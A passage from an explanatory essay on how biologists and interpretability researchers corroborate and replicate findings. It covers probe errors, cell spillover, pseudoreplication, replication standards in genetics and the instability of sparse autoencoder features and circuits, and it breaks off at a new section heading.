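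This is fairly weak support. MS4A1, a gene with no predicted off-target binding, had a correlation of 0.99 in the same comparison, so off-target binding may explain only part of the APOBEC3B signal. The other methods may also have missed a small amount of real APOBEC3B. Disabling APOBEC3B in cells and running the Xenium assay on them would be a stronger test, because any remaining signal would have to come from something other than APOBEC3B.

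Negative-control probes would not reveal this error, because they measure only general background, while the APOBEC3B probes bind strongly to particular genes. More tissue sections would not help either, since the probes would bind the same wrong RNA in each one.

### RNA counted in the wrong cell

Even if every probe is correct, software still has to assign each RNA molecule to a cell. With Xenium's smaller gene panels, the default cell boundary is 5 micrometres out from the nucleus. In *Resolving sensitivity, specificity and signal contamination in Xenium spatial transcriptomics*, Bilous, Buszta and colleagues (2026) examined 41 sections of breast and lung tumours and found that many cells appeared to contain RNA from their neighbours. They used sequencing of isolated nuclei, some from the same tumours, to estimate how much of each cell's signal came from another cell type.

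Such spillover could create false evidence that A switches on B. Suppose T cells with a lot of A tend to sit next to macrophages, another type of immune cell, and the macrophages make B. The software will count some of the macrophages' B in the T cells, so A and B will seem to rise together even if no T cell makes B. Spillover can also hide real patterns. After Bilous and colleagues corrected for it, they found that T cells near tumour cells showed signs of exhaustion, which is a loss of the ability to attack.

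Analysing the data with a second program would not expose the false link. As *Imaging-Based Spatial Transcriptomics* explains, programs that compare gene activity, map neighbourhoods or infer signals between cells all start from the same table of cells and genes. An error in the table affects all of them.

Looking at the original images can be more informative. One analysis of protein images from the pancreas identified "transitional β-cells", apparently an intermediate form of the cells that make insulin. When researchers checked by eye, they found that 94% of these supposed cells were each several cells that the software had merged, according to the review *The good, the bad, and the ugly*.

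### What a comparison of platforms can rule out

Bilous and colleagues summarise several earlier comparisons of spatial platforms. In one, on tissue from a single patient, Xenium detected more RNA than CosMx, while CosMx drew better cell boundaries. Both platforms use microscopy and have to assign molecules to cells, so agreement between them would not rule out spillover.

Two products from the same company can also differ. Bilous and colleagues compared a Xenium panel of about 5,000 genes with a smaller lung panel, using only the 194 genes both cover. About 60% of the cells measured with the larger panel had too little RNA from these genes to pass quality control. The two panels still gave similar proportions of cell types. A biologist could therefore use one to check the other's cell types, but should not conclude from the larger panel alone that a cell lacks B.

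Single-cell sequencing separates cells before measuring them, which avoids spillover between neighbours in the tissue. But separation damages or loses some cell types more than others. For this reason, Maden, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and opportunities to computationally deconvolve heterogeneous tissue with varying cell sizes*, consider single-cell counts an unreliable standard for the proportions of cell types in a tissue. They recommend taking several kinds of measurement from the same block of tissue, including microscopy. Single-cell data can therefore help check whether T cells make B, but they are a poor check on how common T cells are.

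Deconvolution programs, which estimate the mix of cell types from RNA, can also make the same error. Many assume that every cell contains the same amount of RNA. Suppose half the cells in a piece of brain are neurons, and each neuron contains twice as much RNA as each of the other cells. Two thirds of the RNA then comes from neurons, so two programs that make this assumption will both estimate that 67% of the cells are neurons, instead of 50%.

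### Three levels of evidence for a signal between cells

Programs that infer signals between cells need independent checks because their results depend heavily on the analyst's choices. *Chemokine–receptor axes in immune–tumor cell communication* notes that the inferred network can change with the database of molecules, the scoring method and the threshold for counting a gene as active.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Immunosenescence remodels the osteoimmune microenvironment in osteoarthritis*, propose three tiers of evidence:

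1. A program infers the signal from RNA. Liu and colleagues would call such a signal "putative".
2. The sending and receiving cells are close together in the tissue, and researchers have detected the proteins themselves.
3. Blocking the signal or its receptor changes the receiving cell, and ideally restoring it reverses the change.

The tiers come from a review of one joint disease and are not a general standard, but *The ovarian cellular ecosystem in polycystic ovary syndrome* describes a similar progression. The second tier is only as reliable as its measurements. Spillover can make a signalling molecule's RNA appear to come from the wrong cell, and an antibody that binds to other proteins can make the target protein seem present when it is not.

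Interpretability researchers could similarly grade a claim that one feature affects another. If the weights connect the two features, an effect is possible. Both features may also be active on the same input, at token positions that an attention head links. Finally, ablating the earlier feature may change the later one.

### Whether the traditional experiment is the better judge

When a laboratory experiment contradicts a computational result, biologists often trust the experiment. Jafari, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating experimental validation in the Big Data Era*, blame this partly on the phrase "experimental validation", which suggests that the experiment settles whether the computation was right. They prefer "corroboration", because either method can be wrong and an older, smaller-scale experiment may be the less reliable of the two.

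Their examples include Sanger sequencing, long the standard way to confirm a mutation. If 10% of the DNA copies in a tumour sample carry a mutation, a modern machine that reads the site 500 times will find it in about 50 reads. Sanger sequencing combines all the copies into one signal, in which a mutation this rare can be lost. Jafari and colleagues say that the method is unreliable when fewer than about half the copies carry the mutation. Many laboratories put the limit lower, at around 15–20%, but 10% is below both limits, so Sanger sequencing could miss this mutation. A biologist who rejected the mutation because Sanger sequencing didn't detect it would discard a real finding.

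Jafari and colleagues suggest using a modern machine to read the site many more times instead. This method is more sensitive than Sanger sequencing but less independent of the original result. For example, chemical damage to DNA in a stored sample can look like a mutation in both sets of reads.

They also advise researchers to trust methods that collect more data or have higher resolution, which works for their examples but not as a general rule. Xenium measures hundreds of genes in intact tissue, but it can still misidentify a gene if its probes bind to the wrong one. A better check is a method that could detect the effect if it were real and is unlikely to repeat the first method's mistake.

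### Choosing which findings to check

A computational analysis may produce hundreds of findings. Checking them all is usually too expensive, so researchers often check only the few with the strongest statistical support. In *A statistical approach to selecting and confirming validation targets in -omics experiments*, Leek, Taub and Rasgon (2012) show why these checks provide little evidence about the rest of the list.

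One study used data on 805 genes that other researchers had measured with both RNA sequencing and quantitative PCR, a method that measures RNA from one gene at a time. Sequencing identified 591 genes whose activity seemed to differ between brain and other tissue, and 10% of these were expected to be false findings. PCR confirmed all of the top 20. In random samples of 20 from the full list, PCR failed to confirm an average of 1.65 genes, or about 8%. Checking only the top 20 would have made the other 571 look much more reliable than they were.

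A random sample also allows the researcher to estimate how many findings on the whole list are false. If the researcher checks n findings, k of them fail, and every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

false share = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

Leek and colleagues applied this approach to a study that reported 388 findings and claimed that fewer than 1% were false. The study had checked 31 of them, and 3 failed. The estimated share of false findings is 4/33, or about 12%, with a plausible range from 4% to 25%. The 31 were not a random sample, so the true share could lie outside this range. Another study reported 53 regulators of gene activity and confirmed the top two. Two successes are consistent with anything from 1% to 70% of the list being false.

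The same problem arises when an interpretability paper presents a few striking features from a sparse autoencoder that has thousands. Such examples can show that some features are meaningful, but not that most are. To support a claim about the whole dictionary, a researcher could draw 50 features at random, name each one, and test the names with a second method. If 12 names fail, the estimated failure rate with a uniform prior is 13/52, or 25%, with a range of roughly 14% to 37%. In a dictionary of 10,000 features, that would mean roughly 1,400 to 3,700 wrong names.

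Choosing texts at random also matters when studying a single feature. Researchers usually name a feature based on the texts on which it is strongest. But F may respond very strongly to false statements and more weakly to any mention of a capital city. The researcher should therefore also check texts drawn at random from the middle and bottom of F's range.

### Independent methods for a neural network

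Independent methods are hard to find for neural networks because most methods use the same activations. Probes and sparse autoencoders read them, and activation patching changes them. Software records activations exactly, so there is no equivalent of an unselective antibody. The errors these methods share come from which texts researchers choose, their assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, and the name they give that direction.

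Suppose a researcher believes that F, a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, encodes falsehood. One way to check is to train a second dictionary of a different design, such as a transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives. If the second dictionary also contains a direction close to F, then F is probably not an accident of one training run or one design. But both dictionaries may have learned from the same texts, both represent activations as sums of directions, and the same person may name the features. Both could therefore contain F even if it responds to a pattern in the wording rather than to falsehood.

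Analysing the weights requires no example statements, so a badly chosen set cannot distort the result. The researcher multiplies F's direction by the weights of the model's later parts to see which of them F could affect and which words it could promote. The result still depends on F's direction being right. It also shows only possible effects, because a connection in the weights may hardly matter on real text.

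Researchers have successfully combined weights with other evidence in small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a cycle, as on a clock face. They concluded that it turns numbers into rotations around a circle. The activations, the weights and the effects of ablation all supported this account.

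A behavioural test measures only the network's answers, so it makes no assumption about directions. If the model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones on a new topic, F is unlikely to be a reliable indicator of falsehood there. Success does not show that the model uses F, because another representation of falsehood could produce the same answers. If the new statements have the same wording flaw as the old ones, that flaw can affect both the test and the autoencoder.

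Changing the training data takes more work but can remove that flaw. A researcher could invent a "Varn Tower" and train one copy of the model on texts that place it in Oslo and another on texts that place it in Madrid. F should be stronger on "The Varn Tower is in Madrid" in the first copy than in the second. Because the sentence is the same in both tests, its wording cannot explain the difference.

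Familiarity could still explain the result, because each copy's training texts pair the tower with one city more often than the other. So the texts should mention both cities equally often, for example by including sentences such as "The tower is not in Madrid." Further training may also shift the model's directions, so the researcher has to check that F still works on ordinary statements.

These four methods can also share errors with each other, as the table shows.

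| Pair of methods | An error that could mislead both |
|---|---|
| Second dictionary and weight analysis | The network represents falsehood in some form other than a direction |
| Second dictionary and behavioural test | The false statements have similar wording |
| Second dictionary and changed training data | The true statements are more familiar to the model than the false ones |
| Weight analysis and behavioural test | The researcher has misunderstood how F should affect the answer |
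| Weight analysis and changed training data | The researcher has the wrong direction for F |
| Behavioural test and changed training data, if both use the model's answers | The model tends to answer "Yes" whatever the question |

Weight analysis and behavioural tests have the least in common, because weight analysis needs no statements and behavioural tests need no directions. But they measure different things, so the researcher needs a prediction that connects them. For example, if the weights suggest that F directly promotes the word "No", a model that relies on F should tend to answer "No" even when asked "Is this false?" about a false statement.

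### A case where editing contradicted tracing

A second method overturned an influential conclusion about where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". They added random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Restoring them in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the name, recovered much of the probability the model had given to the correct answer. They concluded that these layers store such facts, and developed a way to change a fact by editing the weights of one of these layers.

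If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows the largest effect. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that, for the standard task of replacing one fact with another, the tracing results did not help in choosing which layer to edit. They could change facts by editing layers where tracing had found little effect. In one variant of the task, tracing results helped predict whether an edit would succeed, but the choice of layer was a much better predictor.

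The two methods have different weaknesses. Tracing depends on noise that would never occur in normal use. Editing adds no noise, but it may override a fact without touching the place where the model stores it. Their disagreement refutes the claim that tracing identifies the best place to change the fact. It does not show that the tracing measurements were wrong, since information about the Space Needle may well pass through the middle layers on its way to the answer.

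## Repeating a finding across samples, laboratories and models

Even if two independent methods agree that lowering A lowers B in T cells, the claim may be wrong about T cells in general because all the cells came from one unusual donor. Researchers have to try to obtain the result again to find out whether it depends on chance, the donor or the laboratory. Scientists use "replication" for several kinds of repetition, which reveal different problems.

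| What someone repeats | "A switches on B in T cells" | "F encodes falsehood, and the model uses it" | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analysis | Run the original code on the original counts | Run the original code on the same model and statements | Bugs, missing files, undocumented choices |
| The measurement | Sequence more T cells from the same donors | Test the same model on new statements | Chance in the choice of cells or statements |
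| The study, with new individuals | Use T cells from new donors | Train another copy of the model, or use a different model | A peculiarity of one donor or one model |
| The study, in another laboratory | Use another team's guides, reagents and protocol | Let another team write its own code and statements | Choices that the first team did not know mattered |

More changes with each row, so a success further down is stronger evidence, but a failure is harder to explain.

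### Rerunning the code

Interpretability researchers should find the first row easy, since a network doesn't age and software can copy it exactly. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this works using MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that read a piece of interpretability research, run its code, try to reproduce its results and check whether the findings hold for new data or models. The agent that reproduces the results cannot see the original report, so it cannot copy the numbers.

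More than 90% of the 30 research outputs tested had at least one reproducibility failure. Ten were attempts by AI agents to repeat established papers, ten were answers by AI agents to open-ended questions, and ten were code repositories written by people.

The 90% figure does not mean that nine in ten findings were false, because many failures came from missing packages or code that crashed, and the AI agents that did the research often fixed such errors a few steps later. The scoring was also strict, since an output failed a check if it failed in any of three evaluation runs. Many of the outputs came from AI agents, so the figure is a poor guide to papers by human researchers.

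Some failures did affect the results. In one output, the measured agreement between a circuit and the full model was 0.66, but all three reruns gave 0.72, a difference of more than 8%. The original agent had used only some of the examples in its calculation, and a reader of the report could not have known that the number depended on which examples the agent kept.

Human judges found 87 failures in the 30 outputs. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and 51 others that the judges had missed. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and each output had only one judge, so the comparison doesn't show how often two people would agree. MechEvalAgent agreed with the judges more than 80% of the time, while versions that could not run the code agreed only about 45% of the time. This is good evidence that reviewers need to run code as well as read about it.

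### Many cells from few donors

Code can run without errors and still analyse the data wrongly. A common mistake is pseudoreplication, which means treating measurements as independent when they are not. Cells from one donor share genes, diet, medical history and a sample-processing date. Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, found that cells from the same person were more alike than cells from different people in all ten pancreatic cell types they examined.

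A standard formula from survey research gives the cost of this resemblance. With k donors, m cells from each and a correlation ρ between cells of the same donor, the data are worth about

n = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent cells. For three donors with 1,000 cells each and a correlation of 0.05, that is 3,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) = 3,000 / 50.95, or about 59. Sequencing more cells from the same donors hardly helps:

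| Donors | Cells from each | Total cells | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 50 independent cells |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 59 independent cells |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60 independent cells |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 101 independent cells |

Even 59 is too high for a claim about people in general, because there are only three donors. Suppose a biologist compares three patients with three healthy donors and finds that B is higher in every patient than in every healthy donor. There are 20 ways to divide six people into two groups of three, and in two of them one group has the three highest values. Chance alone would therefore separate the groups completely 10% of the time, however many cells the biologist sequenced.

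Analyses that ignore donors give very different results. According to *Perspectives on rigor and reproducibility in single cell genomics*, comparisons of half a dozen samples often produce p-values around 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Zimmerman and his co-authors simulated data with no difference between two groups of five people. A test with a 5% threshold should wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, but a widely used program that treated cells as independent did so 56% of the time with 50 cells per person and 86% of the time with 500.

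Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, found the same problem in real data. They took blood cells from the untreated group of an experiment, divided the donors at random into two groups and looked for genes that differed. No genes should have differed, but methods that ignored which donor each cell came from reported hundreds. These methods also produced too many false positives in thirteen other datasets. In spatial data from the spinal cords of healthy mice, they reported thousands of genes in each region. In simulations, adding cells made the problem worse and adding donors reduced it.

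The simplest remedy is to add up the counts from each donor's cells of one type and compare donors instead of cells, a method called pseudobulk. Squair and his colleagues compared it with the most popular cell-by-cell test on mice with spinal cord injuries. They then used tissue microscopy to check 19 genes that only one of the two methods had reported, and confirmed five of the six from pseudobulk and three of the 13 from the cell-by-cell test. These numbers are small, but they agree with the results from the random splits.

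Pseudobulk and mixed models are both far better than ignoring the donors. Zimmerman and colleagues prefer mixed models, which keep the individual cells and add a term for each donor, because they found pseudobulk too conservative, particularly when some donors contribute many more cells than others. Squair and colleagues found that mixed models did no better than pseudobulk on datasets of 500 or more cells, and took an average of 13.5 hours per cell type even on reduced datasets.

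The choice can change the biological conclusion. *Avoiding false discoveries in single-cell RNA-seq* reanalysed the first single-cell dataset on Alzheimer's disease. The original analysis found most of its affected genes in neurons, the most abundant cells, and only 3% in microglia, the brain's immune cells. The reanalysis, which used pseudobulk, found 96% in microglia, which fits genetic evidence that much of the inherited risk acts through these cells.

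### Many prompts from few templates

Interpretability researchers make the same mistake when they generate thousands of prompts from a few templates. Suppose a researcher tests F on 4,000 statements, inserting 1,000 different names into each of four templates such as "The city of ___ is in ___". If the effects of ablating F have a correlation of 0.2 within a template, the 4,000 statements provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Forty templates with 100 names each would provide about as much as 190.

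The remedy is also the same. The researcher can average the effect within each pattern and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between patterns. When testing a probe, the researcher should leave entire patterns out of the training data, because a random split puts near-copies of the training statements in the test set. If the same cities appear in several patterns, the researcher should leave out some cities as well.

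All 4,000 statements also come from one trained model. Whether that matters depends on the claim. An engineer who wants to monitor LLaMA-2-13B needs to know how F behaves in that model, so new statements are the right replicates. For a claim about language models in general, many statements from one model are like many cells from one donor. Even networks of the same design can turn out differently after training, as did one of the four small transformers that Sharma and colleagues trained to match verbs to subjects.

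Training new copies of a large model is too expensive for most researchers, but some can use small models that others have already trained several times. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) released the PolyPythias, which bring the total to ten training runs for each of five sizes of the open model Pythia, up to 410 million parameters. A researcher can look for F in all ten copies of one size and report how many have it.

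### How genetics changed its rules

After years of results that did not hold up, geneticists learned to require that findings be repeated in new individuals. When measuring DNA was expensive, they tested a few variants in "candidate genes" that seemed biologically relevant to a disease. For depression, the most popular was a variant in the gene for a protein that transports serotonin. One paper, which had been cited more than 8,000 times by 2018, reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version of this variant.

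*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) tested the 18 genes most often studied for depression. It used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people and an analysis plan registered in advance. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. One variant had a tiny effect on one of eight measures of depression, and one gene showed an association in one large sample but not in the other. A variant of the serotonin transporter gene had no clear effect, whether or not people had experienced stressful events.

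Border and colleagues used simulations to test an objection from defenders of the older findings, who had argued that large studies measure depression poorly. They found that they would almost certainly have detected effects of the size the small studies reported even if half of the diagnoses had been made by coin toss. As a positive control, they found that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by a factor of about 1.66 in the same data.

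Small samples and selective publication can explain most of the earlier successes. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of genes and environments, which had a median sample of 345 people. Reliably detecting the strongest single variant in a large study of depression would take about 34,100 people. In the review, 96% of new findings were statistically significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate them were.

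Even real effects look too large when a small study discovers them, which geneticists call the winner's curse. Suppose the true effect is 1 and the study's standard error is also 1, so only estimates above 1.96 count as significant. The study then has a 17% chance of detecting the effect, and significant estimates average about 2.5. If a second team assumes the true effect is 2.5 and chooses a sample size that would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, its actual chance is about 20%. Replication samples should therefore be larger than the original, as *Genome-Wide Association Studies* recommends. An interpretability researcher who picks the feature with the largest ablation effect out of thousands should also expect that feature's effect to be smaller on new statements.

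In 2007, a working group of the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) published standards for replication in *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association*. Researchers had been using the term loosely. For example, several groups reported confirming a link between the gene DTNBP1 and schizophrenia, but they found different risk variants within the gene. The working group's criteria, as listed by NHGRI, require a large enough sample, the same variant or one that is always inherited with it, an effect in the same direction, and the same or a very similar population.

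The working group also wanted journals to publish well-run studies that fail to replicate a result. It suggested that a journal seek follow-up studies within about three to nine months of publishing a new finding. A failure to replicate a finding in a population with different ancestry does not necessarily refute it. The measured variant may only be a marker for a nearby variant that causes the disease, and the two may not occur together in the other population.

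Geneticists also adopted a much stricter p-value threshold for studies that scan the whole genome, usually 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants. At the ordinary threshold of 0.05, a million tests would produce about 50,000 false positives.

The new rules seem to have worked. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* cites replication rates of 76% to 85% for known associations in several large collections of health records and DNA. These rates are only roughly comparable with the earlier 27%, which concerns interactions between genes and environments, which are harder to detect. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* (2008) objected at the time that even powerful, well-designed studies would often fail to replicate genome-wide results. For example, Border and colleagues retested 16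 variants from a large study of depression, and three passed. Given their sample size and the small effects, they would have expected between two and seven to pass even if all 16 were real.

Research on truth directions could adopt a rule like the one about variants. If one team finds a truth direction at layer 12 with statements about cities, and another finds one at layer 20 with statements about chemistry, the second team has not replicated the first team's finding. To replicate it, the second team would have to test the first team's direction, or use the first team's procedure and say beforehand how similar the result must be to count as a replication.

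### Two institutes and the same cell lines

The Broad Institute in the United States and the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain independently used CRISPR to disable almost every gene in hundreds of cancer cell lines, to learn which genes each line needs. *Agreement between two large pan-cancer CRISPR-Cas9 gene dependency data sets* (Dempster, Pacini and colleagues, 2019) compared the two institutes' results for the 147 lines and more than 16,700 genes that both had tested.

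Across all combinations of a gene and a cell line, the two sets of unprocessed scores had a correlation of 0.63. This is partly because some genes are essential in every line, so two experiments will agree about them even if neither can tell one cancer from another. A harder test is to compare scores across cell lines for each of the 49 genes that only some lines strongly depend on. The median correlation for these genes was also 0.63. For all genes it was 0.19, which is expected because losing most genes makes little difference to any line, leaving only noise to compare.

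The institutes also looked for mutations and other features that predict which cell lines need a gene. They found 71 such associations in the Broad data and 90 in the Sanger data, with 55 in both. Of all associations tested, 99.2% had the same direction in the two datasets.

The disagreements were also systematic. Software that grouped the cell lines by similarity separated them perfectly by institute. After a standard correction that gave each gene a similar average and spread in both datasets, 60% of the profiles most closely matched the same cell line from the other institute.

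Dempster and colleagues traced the disagreements to differences in method. The two institutes used different guides, and some guides cut poorly. For example, Sanger found that most cell lines need the gene EIF3F, but the Broad did not, and software that predicts guide quality from DNA sequence rated the Broad's guides for that gene as worse. The Broad also let cells grow for 21 days and Sanger for 14. Genes whose loss kills cells quickly had similar scores at both institutes, while genes whose loss kills them slowly had a median score of −0.40 at the Broad and −0.27 at Sanger, where 0 means no effect and −1 is typical of an essential gene. The growth medium explained a few disagreements. Cells needed the gene for making the nutrient asparagine mainly when the medium contained none, and only the Broad used such a medium.

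The institutes then tested the two main explanations by exchanging methods. When the Broad repeated its experiment on one colon cancer line with Sanger's guides and a 14-day schedule, the variance of the differences from Sanger's scores fell from 0.049 to 0.025. A breast cancer line gave a similar result. When Sanger used the Broad's guides, its results were noisier and differed more overall from the Broad's scores, although the systematic part of the difference shrank. Swapping the institutes' stocks of the colon cancer line made hardly any difference.

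Results for five of the 49 selective genes agreed poorly between institutes. For those five, different guides against the same gene also disagreed within each institute, so a single laboratory could have used that disagreement as a warning.

Even when two datasets agree, an algorithm's findings in one may not all replicate in the other. *SuperDendrix algorithm integrates genetic dependencies and genomic alterations* describes a program that searched the Broad data for genes that cells need only when they have certain mutations. Of the 110 associations it found, 45 were also significant in the Sanger data. When the program could also use cancer type, 146 of 210 associations were significant in the Sanger data. Some of the others may be real associations that the Sanger data had too few suitable cell lines to confirm.

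Two interpretability teams that disagree about F could exchange methods in the same way. One team would rerun its experiment with the other's statements, then with the other's ablation method, then with the other's score. Each step takes minutes in software, and the change that makes the results begin to match is the cause of the disagreement.

### Wrong results that replicate

A finding can replicate across laboratories and still be wrong if they all make the same error. For example, early studies of cancer genomes identified titin, the gene for a giant muscle protein, as a cancer driver, meaning that mutations in it help tumours grow. Titin has the longest protein-coding sequence of any human gene, at more than 100,000 DNA letters, while a typical gene has 1,000 to 2,000. If tumours have two random mutations per million letters, about 18% will have at least one in titin, compared with about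 0.3% for a gene of 1,300 letters.

Titin is therefore frequently mutated in many kinds of cancer, and Jafari and colleagues point out that new groups of patients would very likely "validate" it again. More patients would only make the result look more certain. Titin dropped off the list when researchers improved the statistical model to account for how often each gene mutates without benefiting the tumour. The mutations were real and accurately measured, but the earlier model was wrong about how many to expect by chance.

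A truth direction could replicate for the same sort of reason. If the false statements in a popular dataset mention Rome more often than the true ones do, a probe trained on that dataset will succeed in Llama, Pythia and any other model that represents the word "Rome". Success in ten models would seem to confirm the finding, but the probe would also succeed in a network with random weights, so a researcher should run the controls before attempting replications.

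### Features that depend on the random seed

A seed determines the random numbers from which a sparse autoencoder starts training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in this seed and matched their features by the similarity of their directions. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between seeds. Paulo and Belrose also found differences between seeds in other layers, in two other models and with several autoencoder designs. Designs that allow a fixed number of active features varied more between seeds than the older design, which penalises the sum of the features' strengths.

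Song and colleagues (2025) replied that suitable training choices can make features much more consistent between training runs. They paired each feature with its best match in an autoencoder trained from another seed, and reached an average similarity of 0.80 on a language model's activations, where 1 means identical directions. They want papers to report this kind of number routinely. The two results measure different things, because an average of 0.80 can include many features with no close match.

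A feature that appears with only one seed may still correspond to something in the network. The network may have more meaningful directions than the autoencoder has room for, so each run recovers a different selection. One run may also have a single feature for false statements where another has separate features for false statements about geography and about history. To check for this kind of split, a researcher can try to rebuild F's direction from a few features of the second autoencoder. If that works, the two autoencoders captured the same information but divided it differently, and the claim should be about that information rather than about F as a unit.

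Stability across seeds is also weaker evidence than it looks. Every run uses the same model and texts, so a new seed only repeats the analysis, as in the first row of this section's table. Finding F again can show that it isn't an accident of one training run, but not that the model uses it.

### Circuits that change with the inputs

Circuits can vary even more easily. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They made four sets of inputs, each with tokens from a different frequency band, from rare to common in the training data, and a control set that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They then used ACDC, a program that tests a network's connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Three runs per model and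 input set gave 75 circuits.

Circuits from different frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences alone don't show that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on every band, the connections specific to one band helped on the others too. In all models but the smallest, the connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not reduce performance. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits that performed the same function.

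The likely reason is redundancy. If either of two connections is enough, the program can remove one but must then keep the other, and a small difference in the inputs determines which one it removes.

As a positive control, they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different parts for each rule. Their method detected the difference in those networks. This makes the null result for word frequency more convincing, although very small effects, or differences in the features inside each part, remain possible.

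A common shortcut for scoring a circuit keeps every outgoing connection of any part in the circuit, not just the connections that the program selected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so circuits that differed in quality could all look nearly perfect.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the opposite mistake, in which one circuit contains two mechanisms. They scored circuits by faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than having no circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on tracking which object is in which box. A circuit for the box task scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found using a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A researcher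 could not tell from these high scores that the circuit combined two separate mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues then tested variants of a single task, such as asking about the first box in a list or the eighth. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In one model, the circuit for the first box scored 0.93 on its own variant but 0.27 on the eighth box.

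Overlap between two circuits was a poor predictor of whether each would work on the other's inputs. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. So although the two papers seem to disagree about whether models use one mechanism or several, both support running each circuit on the other's inputs instead of comparing diagrams. Rai and colleagues allowed for chance in the choice of test prompts, but not for the variation between repeated searches that Bayat Makou and colleagues found, so a few of the failures Rai and colleagues reported may come from the search.

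### The part, the circuit or the algorithm

Before repeating a study, researchers need to decide which results should come out the same. If they use the same trained model, a part, such as an attention head, that mattered for one set of sentences should also matter for new sentences of the same kind. They can't expect this of the same numbered part in a model from another training run, because the numbering of heads and neurons is arbitrary, and a network works identically if its neurons swap positions along with their connections. In a second model, researchers can only look for a part that passes the same tests.

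The circuit need not repeat either, if several sets of connections can do the same job. Biologists are used to this, since two species can regulate the same process through different genes. The algorithm seems more likely to repeat, but it can also differ between networks. Nanda and colleagues found that their small transformer adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on the same task and found that some averaged two points on the circle instead, depending on design choices such as the network's width.

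Vague descriptions of an algorithm are also too easy to replicate. "The model finds the earlier occurrence and copies the next token" is true of any network that performs the copying task, because it describes the task. A description has to let researchers predict something that the correct answers do not already imply, such as an intermediate value they can read and change, or the kind of mistake the network will make.

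What must repeat also depends on how the finding is used. An engineer who uses F to monitor a model needs that exact direction to keep working, including after further training. The claim that language models represent falsehood requires only that each new model have some direction that passes the tests for F.

### Two accounts of the same kind of network

Two peer-reviewed papers reached conflicting conclusions about how small networks combine permutations, or reorderings of a set of objects. Given two reorderings, the trained network outputs the result of doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that it sorts the reorderings into groups, for example by where one object ends up, and works out the answer from these groups.

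Rerunning either team's code would have reproduced that team's result. Wu and colleagues (2025) found further structure in such networks that accounted for parts of both explanations. They also proposed testing any explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. With their own explanation, they could prove at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks they trained on reorderings of five objects. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee by themselves.

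Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue that peer review before publication is not enough. Both papers were partly right, but their experimental methods made the results impossible to compare, and readers could not know this until the third paper appeared. Lan and colleagues propose continuous review on a public platform, where researchers can add replications, failed attempts, criticisms and partial results to a published claim at any time. Much of this material is now scattered across forum posts and private messages.

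The platform would also record which experiments and earlier claims each claim relies on. If a team showed that a popular set of true and false statements had flawed wording, readers could find every claim about truth directions that used it. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to develop from what reviewers learn on the platform, and warn against treating them as a checklist that proves a study right.

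They have not tested the proposal and acknowledge that it will be of little use unless many researchers take part. Geneticists had a stronger incentive, because by 2008 reviewers of genome-wide studies commonly asked whether a finding had been replicated. Reviewers for interpretability conferences could ask the same, at least for claims about models that other teams can download.

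## Testing methods on known answers and blind predictions

A method can make the same mistake in every replication, as happened when studies kept wrongly naming titin as a cancer driver. Researchers can measure how often a method is right by running it on cases with known answers, which is called calibration. They can also commit to predictions before anyone has measured the outcome. Clinical geneticists have detailed rules for calibration because a patient's treatment can depend on whether a laboratory test is right.

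### Grading a laboratory test

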